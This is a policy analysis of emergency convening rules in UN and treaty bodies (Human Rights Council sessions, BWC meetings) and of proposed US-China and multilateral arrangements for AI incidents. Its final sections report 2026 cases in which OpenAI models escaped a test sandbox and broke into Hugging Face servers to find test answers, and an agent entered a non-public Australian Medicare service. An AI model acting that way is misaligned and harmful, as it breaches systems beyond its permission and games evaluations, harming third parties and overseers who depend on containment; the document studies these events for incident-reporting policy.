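| Democratic Republic of the Congo | 2 | 2008, 2025 |
| Iran | 2 | 2022, 2026 |
| Islamic State in Iraq; Boko Haram | 2 | 2014, 2015 |
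| Food prices; the financial crisis; Haiti's earthquake | 3 | 2008, 2009, 2010 |
| Nine other countries, once each | 9 | 2009 to 2022 |

Critics see bias in Israel's 23% share. *UN rights council calls 9th urgent session on Israel* (2021), a statement by the Geneva advocacy group UN Watch, left out six sessions that in the group's view criticised no particular country. Of the 24 that remained in May 2021, nine were about Israel, or more than 35%. UN Watch also complained that Arab states had initiated these sessions and that none had condemned violence by Hamas.

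The same count can also be read more charitably. Six of the first 12 sessions concerned Israel, but only three of the next 27 did, and none after May 2021, even though a far larger war in Gaza began in October 2023. Several of the nine sessions took place during or soon after wars in Lebanon or Gaza, which are the kind of event special sessions are for. Because 16 of the Council's 47 members can convene a session, any group of states that can organise quickly also has an advantage, whatever the subject. According to Anadolu Agency's *UN Human Rights Council to hold special session on Rohingya*, Pakistan requested the Council's 40th special session, on the Rohingya in Myanmar, on behalf of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation. The session is due on 7 December 2026, and 25 members had backed it by 5 December.

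The critics have a strong case about the early years but a much weaker one about the years since. Between 2006 and 2009 the Council held six sessions on Israel and one on Darfur, and its single session on Sri Lanka, at the end of that country's civil war, praised the government, according to UN Watch. The share of sessions about one country also cannot show whether any particular meeting was justified, because that depends on what happened and on which comparable emergencies got no session.

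### An emergency session open since 1997

The UN General Assembly's tenth emergency special session began in April 1997 at Qatar's request, after Israel decided to build 6,500 homes at Har Homa in East Jerusalem. The Assembly adjourned the session without permanently closing it. Global Issues' *What is a UN General Assembly emergency special session* (2023) explains that members can ask to resume such a session at any time, without another Security Council vote.

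By June 2025 the Assembly had resumed the session more than 20 times, according to the United Nations' *Tenth Emergency Special Session*. United Nations University's *Cases of Practice* describes how the session's subject also widened, from a dispute over one housing project to Israel's settlements in general, the barrier it built in the West Bank from 2002, and successive wars in Gaza.

Many of the session's demands had little effect. In April 1997 the Assembly told Israel to stop building settlements, and in July it condemned Israel for continuing, but the settlements kept expanding. In September 2024 it demanded that Israel end its presence in the occupied territory within a year. The session achieved more when the Assembly gave other bodies work that didn't need Israel's cooperation. In December 2003 it asked the International Court of Justice for an opinion on the barrier, which the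 Court delivered the following year, and in December 2006 it set up a register of the damage the barrier had caused.

It is harder to say whether repetition itself weakened the session. The Assembly did not meet in it between January 2009 and December 2017, so it was hardly routine. In October 2023, with the Security Council deadlocked over Gaza, the open session let the Assembly start debating within days of a request. Governments now use the eleventh emergency session, on Ukraine, in the same way, and the United Nations' *Eleventh Emergency Special Session* lists a meeting on 24 February 2026, four years after the invasion. Support for the IAEA Board's resolutions on Ukraine shrank between 2022 and 2026, but the United States had changed its position by then, and repetition does not explain that change. An emergency session that stays open for decades is in effect a standing agenda item.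 That can be useful, but people can no longer infer from the word "emergency" that something new has happened.

### Cuba's insects, 1997

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors to check compliance. Article V requires the parties to consult each other about problems. Later review conferences turned this into a procedure that lets any single party request a formal consultative meeting, which must open within 60 days. By the end of 2022, governments had used it twice.

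The Trench's *Treaties are like roses* (2022), an article by the arms control researcher Jean Pascal Zanders, reconstructs the first case. On 21 October 1996 an American plane equipped to spray drug crops crossed Cuba on an authorised flight. On 18 December Cuban officials found *Thrips palmi*, a crop-eating insect, in Matanzas province. Cuba concluded that the plane had released the insects. The United States replied that the pilot had seen a Cuban airliner below him and used his smoke generator to mark his position.

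On 30 June 1997 Cuba requested a meeting, which opened on 25 August. Some governments doubted that the treaty covered insects, but they agreed to hear Cuba without settling that question. The United States opposed Cuba's request for a mechanism to investigate, and the meeting took no action on it. According to a news report archived by the Federation of American Scientists, the chairman, British ambassador Ian Soutar, told reporters that the flight and the infestation were both real but that the meeting could not establish that the flight had caused the infestation.

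The BWC *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997) records that some parties thought questions remained open, while others thought that holding the meeting had itself fulfilled the duty to consult. The parties gave governments until 27 September to send comments, including from their technical experts, and twelve did so. On 15 December Soutar wrote to all the parties that it had "not proved possible to reach a definitive conclusion", partly because the subject was complex and time had passed.

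Neither Cuba nor the United States had pushed very hard for an answer, and Cuba did not pursue the matter further. The Trench points out that Cuba did not ask the UN Secretary-General to investigate, and that the United States did not request a genetic analysis that might have shown where the insects came from.

### Russia's charges against Ukrainian laboratories, 2022

After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia claimed that the United States was funding military biological research there, and raised this at the Security Council three times between March and May. At the third meeting, its ambassador said that "only our special military operation" could stop the work, so the charge also served to justify the invasion. Each time, UN disarmament officials replied that they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine.

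Russia requested a consultative meeting on 29 June. It opened on 26 August, two days inside the limit, and did its main work in private from 5 to 9 September. Lentzos, in *Biological weapon allegations*, lists the four things Russia relied on:

- an American patent that Russia said could have uses in biological warfare
- collections of microbes in Ukrainian laboratories that, it said, had little to do with diseases common in Ukraine
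- a Turkish-made drone with equipment able to spray more than 20 litres of aerosol
- money from the US Defense Department

The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Questions for the United States regarding compliance with obligations under Article IV* (2022) begins with a 2005 agreement between the US Department of Defense and Ukraine's health ministry, whose stated purpose was to keep dangerous pathogens and expertise away from weapon makers. *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation* (Zanders, 2023) shows that many of the supposedly secret documents had been on public websites for years, and that the United States and Ukraine had described much of the work in their own reports under the Biological Weapons Convention.

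Eighty-nine parties, fewer than half the membership, attended the BWC Formal Consultative Meeting, and only Russia alleged a violation. Lentzos sorted the responses using working papers and statements. Eight states, including China, Cuba and Iran, backed Russia's right to ask or said that questions remained. Forty-two rejected the charge, 12 supported the procedure without taking sides, and 25 took no public position. The meeting's *Final report* (2022) states that the parties reached no consensus on the outcome.

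Russia then became the first government to use Article VI, which lets a party complain to the Security Council. In a letter of 24 October, it argued that the Americans and Ukrainians had not given the "necessary explanations", according to Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022). It proposed a commission of all 15 Council members, to report by 30 November. The Council rejected the draft resolution on 2 November. The United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint Concerning Non-Compliance* records two votes in favour (Russia and China), three against (France, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten abstentions. The draft needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even without a veto.

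At the treaty's ninth review conference at the end of the year, Russia blocked any mention of the consultative meeting or the Security Council vote in the final document. As a result, Zanders writes, the parties adopted no formal review of how the treaty was working and barely managed to agree on a work programme up to 2027. The dispute over one meeting had damaged the treaty's regular business, which no other large organisation exists to carry on.

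### Is airing a weak charge a failure or a safety valve?

Cuba's charge was weak on the evidence both governments presented. But the meeting gave Cuba a hearing, made the United States explain itself to other governments and ended with both sides dropping the subject. The Trench judges that the meeting "functioned well as a conflict management process" although it left the facts unsettled. If the other parties had refused to meet, Cuba could have accused them of protecting a powerful country.

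The 2022 meeting had some of the same benefits. It put dozens of governments on record against Russia's charge and produced more than 70 published working papers, whereas the 1997 meeting produced little beyond a short report and a letter. Because governments had already listened to Russia's case, they could also vote on its complaint in November without seeming to dismiss it unheard.

The meeting on Russia's claims did not relieve any pressure. Cuba had complained about one flight on one day, which the United States could answer, but Russia kept adding new claims, so its opponents could never finish answering. Russia was also at war with one of the states it accused, and the accusation was useful to it whether or not anyone believed it. Lentzos warns that nothing prevents Russia from requesting further meetings, which would take time away from strengthening the treaty.

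Inspectors could have checked both claims, had the treaty provided for them. Samples of the insects might have settled Cuba's case, and Cuba had asked for an investigation. It is less clear that inspectors would have satisfied Russia, which rejected the OPCW's findings on Syria. On balance, a hearing is worth holding when the charge concerns a specific event and the accuser might accept an answer. Other governments can tell before they meet whether the charge is specific, but they often learn only afterwards whether the accuser will accept an answer. That is a reason to hear a doubtful complaint once and to be much stricter about the next one from the same government.

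Frequent frivolous requests also seem less likely than one might expect. The BWC lets any party force a meeting, and only two did so in nearly 50 years. Having to defend an accusation in front of others appears to deter most governments.

### Emergencies without a meeting

Missed alarms leave less evidence, because a session that was never held has no minutes. El Fasher, a city in Sudan, is a rare well-documented case. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, had issued more than 20 statements about it in a year, warning of famine under a siege by the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, and of a bloodbath if the city fell.

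El Fasher fell on 26 October 2025, according to L'Orient Today's *UN Human Rights Council begins emergency session on Sudan*. *The Human Rights Situation in and around El Fasher* (2025), a briefing by the Geneva human rights centre GCHRAGD, reports that on 5 November the United Kingdom and four other European countries requested a special session of the Human Rights Council. The Council met on 14 November, 19 days after the city fell and two working days later than its own guideline allows. It asked an existing fact-finding mission to conduct an urgent inquiry. Türk (2025), in *International Community Has Clear Duty To Act*, told the members that the atrocities "were foreseen and preventable".

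An earlier session might not have saved the city, since the paramilitaries had ignored a year of warnings, but it could have put pressure on the governments with influence over them while there was still time to prevent killing. The members could have called a session at any time, but sixteen of them asked for one only after the killing had become news.

Governments sometimes respond to a crisis without calling a special session. The Human Rights Council has never held one on Yemen or Venezuela, but at regular sessions it set up expert investigations of Yemen in 2017 and Venezuela in 2019. Because the Council meets regularly three times a year, urgent meetings are less necessary. The lack of a special session is more worrying when other governments never learn of the event, for example because a health ministry that fears travel bans keeps quiet about an outbreak.

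### The arithmetic of alarms

Any procedure that reduces false alarms tends to increase missed emergencies. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that officials under an AI agreement review 200 incidents, two of which are real emergencies. Their screen, the test that decides which incidents lead to a meeting, catches 90% of real emergencies and wrongly flags 5% of the other incidents.

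On average, the screen flags 1.8 of the two emergencies (90% of 2) and 9.9 of the other 198 incidents (5% of 198). Of the resulting 11.7 meetings, about 15% (1.8 ÷ 11.7) are warranted. The screen is fairly accurate, but ordinary incidents are so common that even a 5% error rate produces far more false alarms than there are emergencies. If 20 of the 200 incidents were real emergencies, two thirds of the meetings would be warranted with the same screen.

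A regime could add a second screen of equal quality and meet only if both flag the incident. The second screen would pass 90% of the 1.8 real emergencies, leaving 1.62, and 5% of the 9.9 false alarms, leaving about 0.5, so about 77% of meetings would be warranted. But the two screens together would catch only 81% of emergencies (90% of 90%), missing 19%, compared with 10% for one screen. The last row of the table shows the results when a flag from either screen is enough to call a meeting.

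| Rule (illustration) | Meetings | Unneeded meetings | Share warranted | Emergencies missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | 11.7 | 9.9 | 15% | 10% |
| Two screens, both must flag | 2.1 | 0.5 | 77% | 19% |
| Two screens, either may flag | 21.3 | 19.3 | 9% | 1% |

Compared with using a single screen, requiring both avoids about 9.4 unneeded meetings for every 200 incidents but misses an extra 0.18 emergencies, or one for every 52 meetings avoided. The single screen is therefore better if missing an emergency does more harm than holding 52 unneeded meetings. That is very likely when the meetings are video calls among officials, but less obvious when they are full conferences of ministers, especially if ministers stop attending after a run of false alarms.

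The share of warranted meetings also rises to 77% only if the two screens make their mistakes independently. If both rely on the same company's account of an incident, the second will mostly repeat the first one's errors, and in the worst case the share stays at 15%. Requiring one-third of the parties to support a request is another kind of second screen, and it uses different information. But governments also base their support on alliances, so the requirement can block a well-founded request from a country with few allies and let through a poor one from a country with many.

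## What short-notice arrangements for AI exist or have been proposed?

The closest thing to an emergency procedure for AI is a communication channel that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up. Either government could use it to warn the other of a serious incident. Neither has said publicly that a warning must lead to a reply or a meeting, so the channel would carry weaker obligations than the convening rules of the chemical, nuclear and health regimes.

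### The channel agreed in September 2026

The US-China plan grew out of trade talks. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries had agreed on a hotline for AI safety incidents and would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months (ifeng's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026)). On 24 September, China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue during that month's economic consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping confirmed the plan during Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, after a summer of news about AI models breaking into computer systems.

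Each government announced the result in its own words. The American wording below comes from Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), except for the name of the dialogue, which comes from EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

| | United States | China |
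|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "AI-related risks and benefits" |
| The channel | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "communication channel for AI-related incidents" |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |

The White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese announcement used the ordinary name. Many people use "superintelligence" to mean a future AI far more capable than any human, and an official who read the term that way could conclude that the channel did not cover today's systems.

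China and the US also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The memorandum could matter for AI because military commanders would quickly hear about an AI malfunction that looked like a cyberattack.

American and Chinese officials had discussed AI before, in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* recounts that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration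 in Washington. The new channel would probably last longer if permanent officials ran it.

### What the Shenzhen summit settled

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). China's public summary did not list those subjects, according to EconoTimes.

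Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' summit. Trump told NBC that the two had agreed it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI. He added, "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

Bessent was more specific the next day, saying both sides had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. This goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but a minister's account in a television interview is much weaker than a joint text. Bessent did not mention the incident channel in the remarks Reuters reported.

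The summit also showed how little common ground the two countries had. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Three days earlier, the United States had announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. Ng (2026) reported that the dispute over them was still unresolved in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

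The leaders' meeting does not seem to have counted as the promised November round of the AI dialogue. Five days later, Caixin published Gilad Abiri's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) with a caption that still described the round as set for November. Abiri wanted the governments' next talks to cover what developers must do before they release a system. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

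### What a duty officer would not know

Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese electricity supplier's network on a Saturday night. For a warning to reach Beijing in time, the company has to notice the break-in and tell its own government. An American official has to decide the incident is serious enough to report. Someone in Beijing then has to be on duty to receive the message and know who can act on it.

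The two governments have publicly explained almost none of these steps. EconoTimes found no statement of who would staff the channel, which incidents either side should report or what should follow an alert. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, adds that Beijing had not named an office to run its end. It also says the question of who would decide whether an incident seriously threatened national security was unresolved, since China did not want one side to define the threshold alone.

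The 1986 nuclear accident convention settled most of these questions in its text, but its drafters could start from existing IAEA guidelines. Officials working on AI have no equivalent guidelines that both governments accept.

Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a Chinese state media account, says that China and the United States must first agree on what a major risk is and which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control. It says they would then have to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if one side fails to report. According to the commentary, people involved in the talks on the Chinese side said that time was short in September, so they left the specifics for November.

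The hardest question will probably be what happens when a government fails to report. Even the International Health Regulations contain no penalties for this. A first version of the AI channel could do without penalties, but it could hardly work without a definition of what to report and a telephone number for reporting it.

### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

Analysts often cite the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, a pair of offices that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create in 1987, as a model. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026), an article for the American advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, describes the American and Russian centers as a secure, round-the-clock link. They carry notifications required by arms control agreements, and related messages.

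The main advantage of notification is that it is routine. When an agreement requires notice of a missile test, for example, the government planning the test sends a short message in a fixed format. The other side's officers know what it means and can pass it on before a radar operator has to guess why a missile is in the air. A government admits no fault by sending a notice, because both sides send them all the time.

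Al-Sayed thinks a similar link could help if AI agents broke into another country's critical infrastructure. The danger would be greatest where civilian networks connect with military or nuclear command systems, since a government might mistake an accident for the start of an attack. She also argues that designing a standard message would make both governments think through the technical and organisational questions they have so far avoided.

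A government knows what it is doing with its own missiles, but the most advanced AI models belong to private companies. Al-Sayed points out that American law leaves the government with little independent means of spotting problems with them. Companies can give the government access voluntarily, and some of the break-ins of 2026 came to light only because the companies reported them. A hotline between governments is of little use if the government of the country where an incident began doesn't know about it. Al-Sayed therefore considers a hotline pointless without domestic regulation of AI companies, and worries that it would draw attention away from the companies' own responsibility.

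Calling the channel pointless seems too strong. If a company voluntarily reported that its model had broken into a foreign network, the government receiving the report would still need a way to pass on the warning. But the objection does show that the channel would be no faster or more complete than the reporting rules behind it.

The comparison is also weak because the nuclear centers mostly carry notices whose content other agreements have already fixed, and many of those notices concern planned events. The United States and China have no agreement that lists which AI events to report, and AI incidents are usually unexpected. The first message might have to say only that something has gone wrong and that nobody yet knows how far it has spread.

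### Is a channel worth having without trust?

Supporters expect modest benefits. In ThePrint, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said both governments wanted to be sure they could manage a cross-border crisis, and that China doubted whether American regulation of the most advanced models was sufficient. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America called a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring incidents an important starting point, even if the results were likely to be limited. Yuyuan Tantian argues that, over the longer term, governments need reports to build up a record of cases, without which they cannot learn how the risks develop.

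Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly before a crisis comes. The 2024 talks support this view, since a single meeting led to no lasting working contact.

Sceptics doubt that the two countries would know how to use the line. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that they lack shared criteria for when an incident deserves notice and a common understanding of how to respond. A technical failure could therefore still be mistaken for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting by sharing non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could delay even that.

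Distrust between the United States and China is high. The day after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models against computer networks. If Beijing reported that a Chinese model had accidentally entered an American system, officials in Washington might well suspect a cover story.

Distrust is also the reason for having a channel, as it was in 1987. A government would gain from sending a warning if an AI system that originated in its country had already caused visible damage in the other, because the victim will find out anyway and silence makes the incident look deliberate. It would gain very little if a company lost control of a model inside its own laboratory and nothing crossed the border, and the warning would reveal a weakness and perhaps a secret capability. Governments are therefore likely to use the channel to report accidents that the other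 side has begun to notice, but unlikely to use it for early warnings.

Shared criteria would especially help with early warnings. Once both sides have agreed on a list of events to report, an official can send a notice as a matter of procedure, without having to persuade ministers to disclose something embarrassing voluntarily. LaRoche's objection is therefore a good reason to finish the definitions, but there is little reason to delay connecting the line until they are done.

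### What multilateral bodies could do

A channel between two governments leaves out every other country that an AI incident might affect. China's foreign ministry said on 28 September that the UN should remain the main channel for governing AI, and promised to keep talking to the United States (Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026)).

The UN's new bodies for AI are not designed for emergencies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all member states, opened its first meeting in Geneva on 6 July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The General Assembly created it together with an independent scientific panel, which reviews AI research and reports every year. The panel could give governments a common account of an incident some months later, which would help if they disagreed about the facts, but neither body gives them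 a place to meet in the week it happens.

The UN Security Council can meet within a day or two, as it did over Ukraine in February 2022, and it has discussed AI since 2023. In an AI emergency, it could hear from the governments involved and, if it found a threat to international peace, adopt binding demands. But the United States and China, where most of the leading AI companies are based, could each veto those demands. The Council could still refer the matter to the General Assembly under the Uniting for Peace procedure, which allows the Assembly only to recommend action.

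The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It provides for a conference of the parties, and governments outside Europe, including the United States, have signed it. Because the treaty concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, the conference would be better suited to discussing a government's misuse of AI than a model that had escaped its developer's control. China took no part in the negotiations, so the conference would be a poor substitute for the channel that the United States and China lack.

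### What drafts and expert statements propose

Several proposals involve planning the response to an incident before it happens. In 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published a draft treaty that would ban the development of any AI system using more than an agreed amount of computing power. The draft also calls for new communication channels and for emergency response plans that governments would develop and test.

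In September 2024 scientists from China, the United States and other countries met in Venice and issued a statement on AI safety. They recommended agreements under which national AI safety authorities would convene, report incidents to one another and prepare contingency plans. They also called for agreed "tripwires", warning signs in a model's abilities or behaviour that would trigger a response.

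The 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence relies on its Executive Council for short-notice responses. The council would decide by consensus, so a single member could block it from responding on its own initiative to an incident at one of that member's companies.

The Venice proposal would have technical officials meet first. They could compare evidence without having to assign blame, much as nuclear experts did in Vienna after Chernobyl. But they would have only the evidence their own laws allowed them to collect. An American official who depended on voluntary reports from companies might have little to share, and a Chinese counterpart could not tell whether the official was withholding information or did not have it.

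The 2023 draft proposes testing emergency plans, which is the easiest of these ideas to adopt without a treaty. The United States and China could run an exercise with an invented incident and send a practice alert through the channel. They would learn whether anyone answered, whether both sides understood "serious" the same way, and how long the message took to reach someone with the authority to act.

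## Which AI incidents could serve as triggers?

California, New York, the European Union and China each define differently which AI incidents a company should report. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models broke into another company's systems and into an Australian government service. California's and New York's laws apparently didn't require OpenAI to report either event.

### What a trigger has to specify

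A treaty that lets an AI incident set off a meeting has to settle several things in its text:

- what kind of event counts, such as a cyberattack, a death or a model acting outside its developer's control
- how severe the event must be
- whether a near miss counts
- whether the effects must cross a border
- who must report it, and to whom
- how soon the report is due, and when the clock starts

Severity is the hardest of these to define. Drafters can measure it by the harm done, which is fairly easy to prove but triggers a session late. They can measure it by the harm risked, which allows an earlier session but requires a forecast, and the company or government making the forecast has an interest in a low one. The 1986 nuclear accident convention has this weakness, because the state that had the accident judges first whether it could matter to other states. Drafters can also look at what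 the system did. Whether a model entered a network without permission is usually a matter of record, and nobody has to estimate how much harm might have followed.

Near misses are common enough to need their own rule. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth 2026) quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that related incidents had been "happening for a while" inside the company. One day before OpenAI disclosed its part in the July break-in, it revealed that it had shut down another internal deployment after a model left its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Anthropic had reported something similar about its model Mythos in April. Ministers would soon stop attending if every escape triggered a meeting, but governments need companies to report escapes so they can tell whether these are becoming more frequent or more serious.

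### The definitions companies work under now

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the main sets of rules, whose deadlines differ by a factor of five.

| Rule | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, Senate Bill 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
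| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days |

The EU code is voluntary, but developers of the most capable models can follow it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Those that don't sign must show compliance some other way. The code also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. After Chernobyl, the same principle helped the Soviet Union accept a duty to report nuclear accidents.

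The American laws set short deadlines but cover few incidents. Booth reports that both laws apply only to incidents that could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal think tank, told him that companies will therefore report only the most serious incidents. New York's legislature had passed a broader bill, but its sponsor, Alex Bores, says the governor signed a weaker version after lobbying by OpenAI and others.

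China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. More detailed guidelines issued that September sort incidents involving generative AI into ten categories, including AI-generated cyberattacks and model tampering, and four levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues point out that Chinese rules so far deal mostly with harmful content and ordinary security problems, and much less with catastrophes. Still, a scale with several levels suits a treaty better than a single threshold, because it can require a report for less severe incidents and a meeting only for the most severe.

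Rules tied to a model's release can also miss the systems that matter most. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on vetting the most advanced models for up to a month before their public release, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). But OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage the following month.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

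OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets online. They were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the main intrusion to 11 and 12 July. The models ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

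Hugging Face detected the attack, contained it and reported it to the police. It disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the next day its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face. On 21 July, OpenAI informed Hugging Face and publicly disclosed its role.

Whether this was quick depends on which date we count from. OpenAI disclosed its role one day after it made the connection. But in late May, one of its teams had seen an agent, a model working on its own, get onto the internet without permission. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and the managers who dealt with the outage did not know what the earlier signs meant. A rule that gives a company five days from when it "becomes aware" would therefore have to specify whose awareness counts. Counting from the first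 record of a model acting outside its limits would be stricter, and it would be fairer if the first report were allowed to be incomplete.

OpenAI's first report was incomplete. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more detail three days later, and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) updated its first statement to add that the models had also used accounts on four other online services. The full report appeared on 26 August. If states had requested a session on 21 July under the OPCW's 30-day rule, they would have had to meet by 20 August, six days before the full report came out. A reporting rule therefore needs a deadline for the follow-up report as well as for the first notice.

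### The Australian health statistics service, June 2026

The Australian case was smaller and took much longer to become public. An OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending got into non-public parts of a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's universal health scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November.

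| Date in 2026 | Days after the event | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 0 | The agent enters the service |
| 12 August | 54 | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally by this date |
| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible |
| 11 September | 84 | The agency's staff see the email |
| 15 September | 88 | The agency confirms the weakness in its system |
| 19 September | 92 | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator hear of it |
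| 24 September | 97 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |

The dates differ by a day depending on the time zone. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, dates the intrusion to 18 June, and SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) appeared when it was still 23 September in New York. A treaty that sets deadlines in hours should specify a time zone.

Officials said the agent had read non-public files and written its own files to a server, but they knew of no access to personal information. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that three other government systems might also have been compromised. Albanese described the incident in a speech at the UN and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure.

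OpenAI found the intrusion only by reviewing what it called billions of test and training runs. A reporting deadline could not have helped during the first 54 days unless the law had also required the company to look for intrusions. After that, a five-day deadline running from 12 August would have brought the news to Canberra by 17 August, more than three weeks before the email.

The email then went to an inbox for public tip-offs. It described a "security vulnerability", and staff handled it as one. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government, whose procedures were designed to respond to malicious hackers. Officials were unsure how new the event was, so they did not consider its wider significance early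 enough.

Round-the-clock contact points, like those in the 1986 nuclear convention, would be an easy way to keep messages from going to the wrong inbox. A standard form for AI incidents could include a line on whether a system had acted without instructions, so that whoever opened the message would know to pass it to their superiors.

On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, published a notice about the Hugging Face break-in. An OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government system five weeks earlier, but because of the delay, no Australian official read about that intrusion until seven weeks after the notice.

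### Was a report due?

| Definition | Hugging Face | Australian service | Would such an event justify a meeting of states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, critical infrastructure | No | No | Yes, if the effects crossed a border |
| EU code, cybersecurity breach | Probably, from OpenAI | Doubtful | Of technical officials |
| California and New York laws | No | No | Yes, at that scale of harm |
| Chinese guidelines | No, but a Chinese company's model would fit a category | The same | Only at the top level |
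| Australia's planned law | Unclear | Yes, from OpenAI | Not by itself |

The EU's five-day rule is the closest fit for the Hugging Face case. The breach was serious in the ordinary sense, and the models also broke into part of OpenAI's own research network. It is unclear whether the code covers an internal model under test, but that may not exempt OpenAI, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already been released, also took part. If the five days ran from 20 July, the report was due on 25 July. OpenAI had disclosed its role in a blog post by then, but that is not the same as a report to a regulator.

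The Australian intrusion fits the EU code badly because it happened outside the EU and the agent took little of value. Neither event came near the two state laws' thresholds of 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Booth says that OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the Hugging Face break-in, and the same thresholds would exclude the Australian intrusion.

Australia has since decided to require every developer of the most advanced AI operating in the country to notify the government rapidly of incidents, with significant penalties for those that don't. Albanese announced the law on 10 November, and the government plans to legislate in 2027. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that he accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One was to consider compulsory reporting of cyber incidents and of misaligned behaviour, in which a model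 acts against its developers' intentions.

Both events would have met a looser test, such as the WHO's rule that countries must report an outbreak if the answer to at least two of four questions is yes. Both were unusual, and each either crossed a border or could easily have done so, which satisfies two of the questions. A test that loose is suitable for deciding what to report, but it would trigger far too many meetings.

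All these duties require a company to report to the authorities where it operates. For a report to serve as an international trigger, the government that receives it must also be required to tell other governments, and a treaty would add that requirement. In the Australian case, OpenAI wrote directly to the affected agency, which is faster if the message reaches the right person. A treaty could require both direct notice to the affected agency and notice between governments.

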